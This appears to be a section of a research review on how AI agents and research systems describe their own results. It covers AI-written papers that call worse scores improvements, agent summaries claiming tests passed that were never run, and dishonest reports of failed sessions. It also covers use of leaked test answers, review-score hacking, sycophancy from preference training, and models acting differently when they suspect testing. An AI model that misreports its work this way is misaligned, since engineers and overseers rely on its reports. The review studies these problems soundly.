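Most of the models described so far judged someone else's work. Language models now also do the work themselves, as agents that run programs and edit files over many steps and then report what they achieved. If the engineer asks an agent to compress the model, test it and write a summary, the agent is judging its own work, and the engineer may read only the summary.

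Evidence on how AI systems describe their own results in use comes mainly from case reports and monitoring. These show what happens in real work but rarely why, because they don't vary one factor at a time, unlike the experiments on wording.

### Research papers written by AI systems

In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a system that proposes research ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results as a paper. The developers' report, *The AI Scientist* (2024), examines one generated paper in detail. For that paper, the system, running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, tested a new way of generating patterns of points and measured how far the generated patterns were from the true ones, so lower scores were better.

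On a dinosaur-shaped pattern, the score fell from 0.989 to 0.862, which the generated paper correctly called a 12.8% reduction. On another pattern, Moons, the score rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the paper called a "3.3% improvement".

The size of the change is right in both cases. The developers also checked the paper's main results against the experiment logs and found an exact match. But the verdict was wrong, because it described a worse score as a better one. A change of 0.003 might also be due to chance, in which case it would be fair to say that the method made no clear difference on Moons.

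The generated paper reported that the new method needed more computing, so it was not entirely favourable. The developers write that it tended to describe negative results favourably, but they don't say how often.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, independently tested the system using GPT-4o. They asked it to reduce the energy use of a program that recommends films. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and it wrote manuscripts about the other seven. Four of those manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers.

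One manuscript described its algorithm as energy-efficient, citing better accuracy and a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds. Better accuracy is not evidence of lower energy use, and the manuscript did not discuss whether a time saving of less than 1% was larger than the ordinary variation between runs. It also did not discuss the algorithm's higher memory use.

Another experiment compared the standard way of testing models with one that can save energy but cannot, by design, give better results. The energy-saving method appeared to give better results because the system had not rerun the standard method for comparison. The system had also planned to try four settings of the energy-saving method but used the same one every time.

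The AI Scientist judged its ideas generously before running any experiments, labelling all 12 as novel, including two that Beel and colleagues had supplied and knew were not entirely new. The system searches a database of papers by keyword and calls an idea novel if it finds no clear match, so a weak search can easily miss existing work.

The system's built-in reviewer was much harsher. It recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts but missed their most serious errors. It also rejected nine of ten papers written by people, including four that human reviewers had accepted. The system could therefore describe its own results too favourably as an author and judge papers too severely as a reviewer. The two roles have different instructions, so this contrast does not show why the system's judgements differ.

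The seven manuscripts show that a polished paper can contain these mistakes, but a sample this small, based on one dataset and a model from 2024, cannot show how often current systems make them.

### Trying until the result looks good

A report can mislead even if all its numbers and labels are correct. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code and tries to improve the method. It changes the code and runs the experiment, repeating this for up to 50 rounds until a version outperforms the original. It then runs further experiments on that version and writes a new paper.

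Suppose the engineer's agent works this way and none of its changes helps. If a changed model beats the original by chance half the time, the agent has a 97% chance of finding an apparent improvement within five attempts. Requiring statistical significance does not solve the problem, because with a 5% false alarm rate, 50 independent attempts would still produce at least one false alarm 92% of the time. The agent could describe the winning version accurately and still mislead the engineer by leaving out the versions that lost.

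The risk is probably smaller in practice. Miyai and colleagues' system often builds on its best attempt so far, so its attempts are not independent, and some of its improvements may well be real. Human researchers also try many variants and publish the best one. The engineer could test the winner again on new questions to find out how much of its lead was luck.

An automated reviewer gave papers by Miyai and colleagues' system a score of 5.75, compared with 3.30 or less for papers by three earlier systems. But the researchers list interpreting results and detecting fabricated descriptions among the problems they met during development. They also warn of "review-score hacking", which means raising a paper's score without improving the research. A high automated score is therefore weak evidence that a paper describes its results accurately.

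AI systems can also report failures as failures. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* describes a paper that a later version of the AI Scientist wrote about unexpected obstacles to a way of improving neural networks. That paper reported a negative result, and reviewers for an ICLR workshop gave it an average score of 6.33, high enough to pass peer review. Sakana AI then withdrew it, so the organisers never did a final assessment. One paper is weak evidence of how often this happens.

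### Summaries of programming work

Far more people use agents to write software than to write research papers. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' summaries of their work with logs of what the agents had done in 5,851 sessions. The sessions came from developers working on their own projects, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Code. The median session had 59 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and the median summary contained four claims.

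On average, a summary referred to only 9.4% of the actions. Low coverage is acceptable in itself, because a summary that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked a language model to reconstruct the types of action from the summary alone. Its reconstructions scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is perfect. This score is also low largely because the summaries are short, since even an accurate list of four actions out of 59 would score only 0.13.

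Whether the log supports the claims matters more. About a third of the claims described an outcome, such as tests passing, rather than an action. The table shows four claims the researchers checked by hand.

| Claim in the summary | Actions in the log | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | The agent read files and searched their text, but ran no tests | No |
| Changes uploaded to the shared copy | The agent edited files and checked their status, but uploaded nothing | No |
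| Proposed code change submitted | The agent looked up earlier test results and read files, but submitted nothing | No |
| Merged code saved | The agent merged the code, saved it and uploaded it | Yes |

An unsupported claim about an outcome can still be true. The tests in the first case might have passed if someone had run them, but nothing in the log showed that they would. The engineer's agent could write "accuracy preserved" without testing the compressed model and still be right.

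The study does not establish how common unsupported claims are, because its automatic check was unreliable. Simple rules matched some claims to the log, and a language model judged most of the rest. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model had found support for 67% of these claims, and the researchers found it for 36%. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the researchers found unsupported, so its true negative rate was 41%. Like the judges of programming comments, it was too lenient. The researchers chose the sample to cover each type of verdict, so the 36% does not estimate how often claims in summaries are supported in general.

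Many agents had also stated a plan before starting, and on average they abandoned 28% of the planned steps. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan rather than the log (correlation 0.55). For example, the engineer's agent might plan to measure accuracy and speed, skip the speed test, and still write a summary that reads as if it had measured both.

Some of this correlation may come from how the researchers measured it, because they compared both the plan and the summary with the same log. A log with little variety will match neither well, which raises the measured departure from the plan and also makes the summary look closer to the plan. They adjusted for the lengths of all three records, but that does not rule out this explanation.

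Omissions from an agent's summary barely predicted bad work. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions missing from the summary was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

### How often reports contradict the work

AI developers can monitor far more sessions than outside researchers can. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. It measures how often a model's final report contradicts what the model did. The figures come from training episodes, in which the model practises tasks, rather than from customers' work.

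Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports a second measurement from the earlier card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Models had to summarise a coding session with failing tests and some missing features.

| Measurement | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final report clearly contradicts the work | Opus 4.6 | 0.59% |
| Final report clearly contradicts the work | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46% |
| Final report clearly contradicts the work | Mythos 5.1 | 0.18% |
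| Dishonest summary of a failed session | Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Dishonest summary of a failed session | Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |
| Dishonest summary of a failed session | Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| Dishonest summary of a failed session | Mythos 5 | 6.0% |

Sonnet 4.6 has a rate of 0.46% on the first measurement and 65.2% on the second. The criteria differ, but much of the gap probably arises because every session in the second test had gone wrong, whereas a model that has completed its task has no failure to hide.

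Suppose an agent fails at 5% of its tasks and conceals one in ten of those failures. Its reports are then false in 0.5% of all tasks. If a better agent fails at only 2% of tasks and still conceals one in ten failures, the rate of false reports falls to 0.2%, although the agent is no more honest about failing. An engineer whose task has failed faces a 10% risk of a false report from either agent.

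The fall from 0.59% to 0.18% could therefore come partly from better work rather than more honest reporting. Anthropic compared the models on shared training environments, so easier tasks are a less likely explanation. The second test is better evidence about honesty because the failure is always present. On that test, the rate fell from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 to between 3.7% and 6.0% for the newer models.

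The small differences among the newer models mean much less. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the gap between 4.6% and 6.0% may reflect chance or Fable's additional safeguards.

Anthropic designed the check on final reports to flag only clear-cut cases. It should catch an agent that reports passing tests after seeing them fail. But it would miss an agent that calls the engineer's 12 lost questions a "negligible loss", because the adjective doesn't contradict anything the agent did. It would probably also miss the claim of success based on a one-second saving, if both times were correct.

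A model can present a failure too favourably without misstating what happened. According to Digital Applied, Mythos 5 was more likely to present a real bug as a "design decision" than to flag it. A reader of that description learns how the program behaves but is wrongly told that the behaviour is intended.

Anthropic's other measurements of honesty gave mixed results. In simulated conversations and tasks, Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed work less often than earlier models. It scored about the same as recent models on leaving out important facts and failing to disclose its own poor work. It was also more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when instructed to, if the harm seemed low. That could matter if a company tells its chatbot to describe a product favourably.

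Anthropic also checked whether models used leaked answers in a coding task without telling the user. Mythos 5.1 did this much less often than Opus 5, but about as often as other earlier models. If the engineer's agent used test answers it found in a stray file, it could report an accuracy of 91.2% that was correctly calculated but didn't measure performance.

In one piece of real work that Anthropic monitored, it had asked Fable 5.1 to keep count of consecutive alerts that no person had answered. The model wrote that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the count. Anthropic classes this among erratic behaviours that it found in fewer than 0.001% of the outputs it monitored.

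*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises an earlier review of 886 sessions in which Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5. The recurring failures included presenting guesses as facts and skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort. These cases show what can go wrong in ordinary use, but not how often it does.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers found clearer communication in the newest model, Fable 5.2. Clear communication can still be inaccurate. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal outside test in which the model misstated numbers in its own code, materially changing what its solutions appeared to do. The model's explanations were convincing enough on a first skim that peralice suspected the automatic graders of false alarms.

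Fable 5.2 seemed to exaggerate its results about as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The test took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. All these measurements concern Claude models, so they don't show whether an agent from OpenAI or Google would describe its work more accurately.

### Less flattery and more discouragement

Anthropic's measure of sycophancy covers excessive praise, agreement and apology that the user did not ask for. By this measure, Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models. But it did worse than Mythos 5 on a measure called "wet blanket", which covers dismissive and moralising replies, and it was also less warm.

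Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 likewise reports that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" replies. Two models are too few to show that reducing sycophancy causes excessive criticism. Developers change many things between versions, and a third factor could affect both scores.

The combination is still a reason not to rely on a sycophancy score alone. A model that dismissed all its users' work would do very well on a measure of excessive praise but would be no better at telling good work from bad. The AI Scientist's reviewer likewise gained little by rejecting nearly everything.

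A "wet blanket" reply differs from a verdict that is too harsh for the evidence. A model might lecture the engineer about using compressed models in medicine and still assess the 1.2-point drop correctly. Another might politely call the drop unacceptable without asking what the clinic requires. Only the second has misjudged the result, and calling the drop negligible without asking would be the same mistake. Anyone who makes a model stricter therefore needs to check how much good work it now rejects.

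### Who selects, grades and publishes the evidence

People tend to publish striking examples. The mislabelled Moons result and the one-second saving are memorable because the mistakes are obvious once someone points them out. A report that calls a moderate loss "small" is less likely to be published as an example, even if such reports are far more common. Published cases can therefore make the typical mistake look cruder than it is, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents describe their work too favourably.

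The programming sessions are a broader sample, but they include only developers who installed a recording tool. The comparison of summaries with plans also left out more than half of the sessions, mostly because researchers found no stated plan in them. Agents may state plans more often on long or complicated tasks, so the results may not hold for simple ones.

Automated grading can make the rates too high or too low, depending on the grader. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's grader and Anthropic's both miss some false reports, so Anthropic's 0.18% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of all misleading reports.

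A grader that misses the same share of false reports from every model can still show which model is more honest. But newer models may write more convincing reports, so the grader may miss more of their false ones. Suppose an old agent and a new one each write 100 false reports, and the grader catches 60 of the old agent's and 30 of the new one's. The measured rate of false reports would halve with no change in honesty. Hand-checking a sample of reports from each model, including some that the grader did not flag, could reveal this problem.

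The simulated tests have a further complication, because one Claude model, Mythos 5, scored the others. It also led the conversations, with help from a variant of itself. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, making it the first model to do so since Opus 4.7. This does not affect the scores in the 5.1 card, since Mythos 5 was the judge, but it could affect later results if Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 to grade its successors.

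Anthropic also chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and it has a commercial interest in making the model look good. Its card still includes several unfavourable results, such as the model's greater tendency to state falsehoods when instructed to. These results make the card more credible, but outsiders cannot tell what it leaves out.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to check for such omissions by comparing a draft of the card's alignment section with internal discussions. Mythos 5 called the draft "an accurate and unusually candid summary". Its reservations were mostly about omissions, including two incidents that the draft covered only in general terms. Anthropic replied that it needed permission from third parties to describe them.

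The review is itself a language model's favourable verdict on a result. Mythos 5 had access to evidence that outsiders lack and identified specific gaps, which makes its review more useful than praise alone. But Anthropic had told it that the company wanted the section to be broadly accurate, and readers cannot check the internal discussions. "Unusually candid" also implies a comparison with other reports, but the published review names none.

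Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for signs of this suspicion inside Mythos 5.2 during simulated tests. In 43% of the transcripts, the signs appeared connected to a specific choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

These percentages do not show whether the suspicion made the models more honest or less. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. If a model admits failures more readily when it suspects a test, Anthropic's measurements will overstate how honest the model's summaries are in ordinary work.

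## Why verdicts lean favourable: theory and training experiments

Monitoring can show how often a model overstates a result, but not why. Researchers have proposed causes at every stage of a model's development, from the pretraining text to the human preferences used in the final stage of training. Most of the evidence concerns agreement with a user's beliefs, and very little concerns verdicts on results.

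### How a reward can favour agreement

Researchers most often attribute favourable verdicts to training on human preferences. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when such training makes a model agree more with users who are wrong.

Suppose the engineer writes that the loss is negligible, which is wrong because the clinic needs 99% of the original accuracy. The model can agree or correct the engineer. People comparing the two replies prefer the agreeing one 62% of the time. A reward model learns to predict such choices by giving each reply a number, its reward. In the usual design, the first reply's reward minus the second's is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first reply to the second. Here the odds are 62 to 38, so the agreeing reply's reward is about 0.5 higher.

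The developers then train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its original behaviour. Ideally, this training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the reward and *β* is how strongly the training favours high rewards, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If the model originally agreed 40% of the time and agreeing earned 0.5 more reward than disagreeing, it would agree 52% of the time with *β* = 1 and 64% with *β* = 2.

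Shapira and colleagues express the change as a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

change in agreement = Cov(*A*, e^(*βr*)) / *Z*

*A* is 1 if a reply agrees and 0 if it corrects the user, and *Z* is the average of e^(*βr*). Both the covariance and the average are taken over the original model's replies. Agreement therefore rises exactly when the agreeing replies tend to have the larger weights. With only two kinds of reply, the formula becomes:

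change in agreement = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

Here *p* is the original share of agreeing replies, *m*₁ is their average weight and *m*₀ is the average weight of the corrections. For the engineer with *β* = 1, this is 0.24 × (1.65 − 1) / 1.26, or about 12 percentage points.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small when the model is already sure of its answer, so the same reward would raise an agreement rate of 2% to only 3.3%. A biased reward therefore distorts verdicts most if the model was undecided beforehand, which is likely when nobody has stated a standard.

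Agreeing replies can earn a lower average reward than corrections even if people usually prefer agreement. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing replies each beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time because it contains an obvious falsehood. People prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the tenth reply's reward is so low that agreeing earns slightly less on average than correcting. Very gentle training would therefore slightly reduce agreement. With *β* = 1, however, agreement would rise from 40% to 47%, because training would almost eliminate the tenth reply and favour the other nine. Preference training could therefore remove the crudest flattery while increasing the plausible kind.

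The researchers tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using general-knowledge questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts the model's answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had another model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. On the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, choosing from more replies made agreement more common. On the rest, which were most of the prompts, it made agreement rarer and the model more truthful.

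Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting replies. They acknowledge that the reward models may therefore have rewarded an encouraging style rather than agreement itself. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. Agreement was not always a mistake, since one prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

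The theory also suggests a remedy: subtract a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the engineer's case, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the bias exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that their penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing a rise in agreement, but they did not train a model with it. Developers would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when users only imply their beliefs.

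### What people reward

The theory explains what happens if people prefer agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides evidence that they do. It includes three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to affirm their actions or not to.

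Participants rated the affirming replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated affirming replies 9% higher for quality, both in the live conversations and in an experiment where they imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. People who chatted with the affirming version also became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

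A 9% difference is modest, but training can turn a modest preference into a larger change, as it did with the 62% preference in the engineer's example. The main objection is that these people were judging advice about personal conflicts and had no correct answer to check it against. An engineer whose compressed model later failed in the clinic would have good reason to rate the reassuring reply low. Cheng and colleagues also did not train a model on the ratings.

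Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because that person may share the mistaken belief. The difference in quality ratings was also 9% in the imagined conflicts, which suggests that a personal stake is not necessary.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies to their own prompts. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later statement, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

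This explanation is plausible, but the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and reports no tests that removed one change at a time. If the account is right, rewards can restrain sycophancy as well as encourage it, depending on what the developers reward.

The same preference affected OpenAI's decision to release the update. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Since user approval had also been part of the training, relying on it to decide on the release was unlikely to reveal a problem with the training.

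### Before and after preference training

If preference training were the main cause, models should become much more sycophantic at that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this using copies of three small open models that the developers had released after each stage of training.

The first training stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The model then learns to imitate example conversations in fine-tuning, which is followed by preference training. The first test in the table measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The second measures how often it sides with the user's opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third combines several measures of affirmation in personal advice, such as validating the user's feelings and accepting the user's assumptions. All scores are percentages, and higher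 scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Change in last stage, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | −5.4 |
| Abandons a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | +3.3 |
| Abandons a correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | −5.8 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
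| Sides with the user's opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | +2.2 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | +7.2 |
| Affirms the user in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | −2.4 |
| Affirms the user in advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | +4.0 |
| Affirms the user in advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | −0.8 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The average change across all nine was +0.3 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and fine-tuning, and that preference training plays a smaller and less consistent part.

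They also report that the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy of the preference-trained ones. This figure has the same weakness as the engineer's "kept 98.7% of the accuracy". The 92% comes from Tülu 3 on the opinion test, where preference training raised the sycophancy score from 84.8% to 92.0%. The share of answers that went against the user's opinion therefore fell by almost half, from 15.2% to 8.0%.

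Yang and colleagues raise the most serious objection themselves. Larger models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had already been through preference training. The small models may therefore have learned sycophancy from human preferences indirectly, by imitating the larger ones. The results may also not hold for larger models.

The researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data. In each model's internal numbers, they found a pattern that distinguishes answers siding with the user from other answers. They then measured how strongly training examples activate it. Fine-tuning and preference data activated it to a similar degree overall, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

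Preference training teaches a model the difference between preferred and rejected replies, so the number of examples is a poor guide to their effect. In all three models, the preferred replies activated the pattern more than the rejected ones, as the theory of a biased reward predicts. The pattern may also partly reflect a cheerful tone, since the highest-scoring data often contained words such as "glad" and "pleased".

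These findings are compatible with the theory. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favoured agreement on only a minority of prompts, so preference training should raise sycophancy in some tests and lower it in others. Preference training also works by changing how often a model gives replies it could already give, so earlier training stages must have made those replies possible. The theory explains when preference training increases sycophancy, but it does not explain all the sources of sycophancy.

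Scores can also rise during training that rewards something other than human approval. After preference training, OLMo 3 went through another stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Its score on the opinion test rose by a further 11.7 points during that stage, more than during any preference stage in the table. The study does not establish why the score rose.

### Positive and negative words

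A reward model could also treat good and bad news differently, whatever the user believes. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten public reward models score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

Positive words scored higher, as they should for that question. But the scores also differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. The same happened when the question asked for the "best" thing. When it asked for the "worst" thing, the pattern reversed on average, although only five of the ten models showed the reversal.

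Developers usually ask people which reply is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad replies. If so, when reward models score answers about how "effective" a method is, the scores might differ more between "good" and "excellent" than between "poor" and "harmful".

Nobody has shown that this happens with verdicts on results, and the experiment gives only weak support for it. The questions came with no evidence, so the experiment could not test whether replies were more favourable than the evidence justified. The reward models were more sensitive to differences among positive words, but they still scored negative words higher when the question called for a negative answer, so the experiment does not show that they prefer positive words when those are wrong.

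Some noncommittal replies, such as "depends", scored well for both "best" and "worst". A reward like this could encourage the evasive answers that Li, Menon and colleagues observed when users expressed unpopular opinions, though one-word replies are weak evidence for this explanation.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers adjusted for how positive the words were, this held for eight of the ten models when the question asked for the "worst" thing, but only two when it asked for the "best". Developers build reward models from pretrained language models, so patterns learned from ordinary text may carry over into the rewards. A stock phrase such as "negligible loss" might get a higher reward partly because it is familiar, but the study did not test phrases.

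### Learning from published successes

Scientific papers report successes far more often than failures. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that language models inherit this publication bias and so expect too many experiments to succeed. Lee cites evidence from psychology, where 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of studies that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome.

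Lee also cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim that is closer to the engineer's field. They examined 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons. A model trained on such papers would often have seen a new method called superior without a fair test.

This evidence shows that the literature is biased, but it doesn't show that language models inherit the bias. The 2026 papers on this subject mostly propose tests or estimate effects rather than report experiments. Lee proposes giving language models the plans of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking how likely each trial was to succeed. A second experiment would add records of related successes, failures or both. Lee reports no results from either experiment and says the argument is untested.

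In the first experiment, Lee expects models to give failed trials probabilities of success that are too high. A fair test would compare the average prediction with the success rate across all trials, because predictions for failed trials alone can't show whether a model is too optimistic. If 40% of trials succeed and a model gives every trial a 40% chance, it is perfectly calibrated, even though it gives each failed trial a 40% chance. The test would also need to exclude trials whose outcomes may appear in the model's training data.

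*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) tries to estimate the "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or hold up when other researchers repeat the work. The estimated gap is 56 percentage points for psychology (92% minus 36%), about 60 for drug discovery and about 35 for cancer biology.

Chauhan then argues that AI systems for research enlarge this bias when they search for papers, summarise them and evaluate ideas. Chauhan assigns these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is 2.18, based on related research rather than measurements of a working system. The multipliers cannot be taken literally, because multiplying the psychology gap by 2.18 gives 122 points, and a difference between two percentages cannot exceed 100. Chauhan describes the result as an index, so it can illustrate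 how biases might compound but not predict how often a verdict will be wrong.

Chauhan does cite one finding about language models. In a study by Peters and Chin-Yee, summaries written by language models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26% to 73% of cases. This does not show that publication bias caused the overgeneralisation, since a model could exaggerate because people liked exaggerated summaries.

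The simplest version of the argument implies that models will be too confident in scientific hypotheses, but the best models that Igoe, Grand and colleagues tested were too doubtful. The test's design may explain some of that doubt, so the result does not refute the argument. It does make it less likely that models are generally optimistic about science.

Models might instead learn the wording of published papers without becoming overoptimistic about results. A model that picked up the word "negligible" from claims like those Singh audited might still give a reasonable probability that a compressed model will pass a particular test. An experiment could check this by asking a model for both a verdict and a probability about the same result.

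The opinion test is some evidence that pretraining alone can produce agreement, because all three models sided with the user more than 70% of the time before any fine-tuning. But each prompt began with a description of the user's background and beliefs, so a model trained only to continue text may have continued it with a matching opinion, without any tendency to please.

### Agreement and praise inside the model

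The engineer's model might endorse a false claim, flatter the engineer or do both. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) studied whether these behaviours depend on the same internal mechanism. It used simple questions that the models could answer correctly when the user expressed no opinion. In one example, the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5.

For each behaviour, the researchers calculated the average difference between a model's internal numbers in examples with and without it. They then added a multiple of that difference to these numbers while the model answered new questions. If agreement and praise had the same mechanism, increasing one should also increase the other. The table shows the average changes in percentage points. The last column gives the largest change in any other behaviour, including agreement with correct claims.

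| Model | Behaviour the researchers increased | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Agreement with false claims | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Agreement with false claims | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Agreement with false claims | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

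The behaviours were largely separate, although increasing praise in the Llama model had a noticeable side effect. Agreement with false claims was also separable from agreement with true ones, even though both consist of repeating the user's answer. The two looked almost identical early in the model's calculations and became distinct later. A developer could therefore in principle reduce agreement with false claims without making the model reject correct ones.

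The result held on harder questions based on common misconceptions, where the large Qwen model originally agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time. The intervention on this agreement changed it 4.5 times as much as it changed any other behaviour. The evidence about praise is weaker, because the researchers added phrases such as "You are fantastic" to replies, had no realistic test of flattery, and did not distinguish deserved praise from undeserved.

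Agreement and praise could share a cause even if they have separate mechanisms. People might reward both, and preference training could then increase both through different parts of the model. But a developer who reduces one cannot assume that the other will fall. The verdict "highly effective" that the engineer received is not clearly an example of either, because it praises the result rather than the person and may not repeat anything the engineer said. Removing "Great work!" from a model's replies might leave that verdict unchanged.

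### Training a model to be optimistic

Researchers can also deliberately train a model to lean favourable. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, including a version of Qwen3-14B with a tendency called "contextual optimism".

Kane and colleagues trained this model and an ordinary Qwen3-14B further on 200 examples of a related behaviour, "endorsement despite counterevidence", such as recommending that a plan continue after a 9% fall in visitors. Both models rarely did this beforehand. The researchers let the training change only some of the numbers it would normally adjust, which makes a new behaviour harder to learn. Under this restriction, the model with the hidden optimism learned to endorse failing plans more readily than the ordinary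 one.

The experiment shows that training can make a model optimistic, and that this optimism makes it easier to teach the model to disregard bad results. It does not show how such a tendency arises in models that nobody deliberately trained to have it, because a model can learn the same behaviour in several ways.

The method can also reveal behaviours that nobody trained in on purpose. When training could change only 5% of the adjustable numbers, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to claim falsely that it had run code, reaching 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. An earlier search had found prompts that made this model invent code runs, but none that produced the other two behaviours. A similar comparison might reveal whether ordinary models have a hidden tendency to endorse poor results, though it would not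 explain where the tendency came from.

### Which causes fit which verdicts

The proposed causes fit the four sources of a too favourable verdict unevenly.

| Source of the verdict | Causes that fit | Evidence for the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Fine-tuning examples and preference training | Experiments on agreement and advice, but not on benchmark results |
| Favourable bias | People's preference for good news, or a literature full of successes | Theory and untested proposals |
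| A lenient, unstated standard | Papers that call losses "negligible" without a margin | An audit of published claims, but no training experiment |
| Spin | Favourable wording in the text the model receives | Experiments with rewritten abstracts |

Publication bias alone explains sycophancy poorly. It could lead a language model to praise every compression method, but not to praise an engineer's own model more than a competitor's. To do that, the language model must respond to information about who is asking, which it could learn to do from example conversations or from people's ratings.

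Favourable bias needs a cause that doesn't depend on who is asking. The covariance formula could provide one, because it applies to any property of a reply. If *A* marks replies that call a loss negligible, and people generally prefer those replies, preference training will make them more common even when the prompt contains no opinion. This remains a hypothesis, because the studies of human preferences tested replies that affirm users rather than replies that give good news about results.

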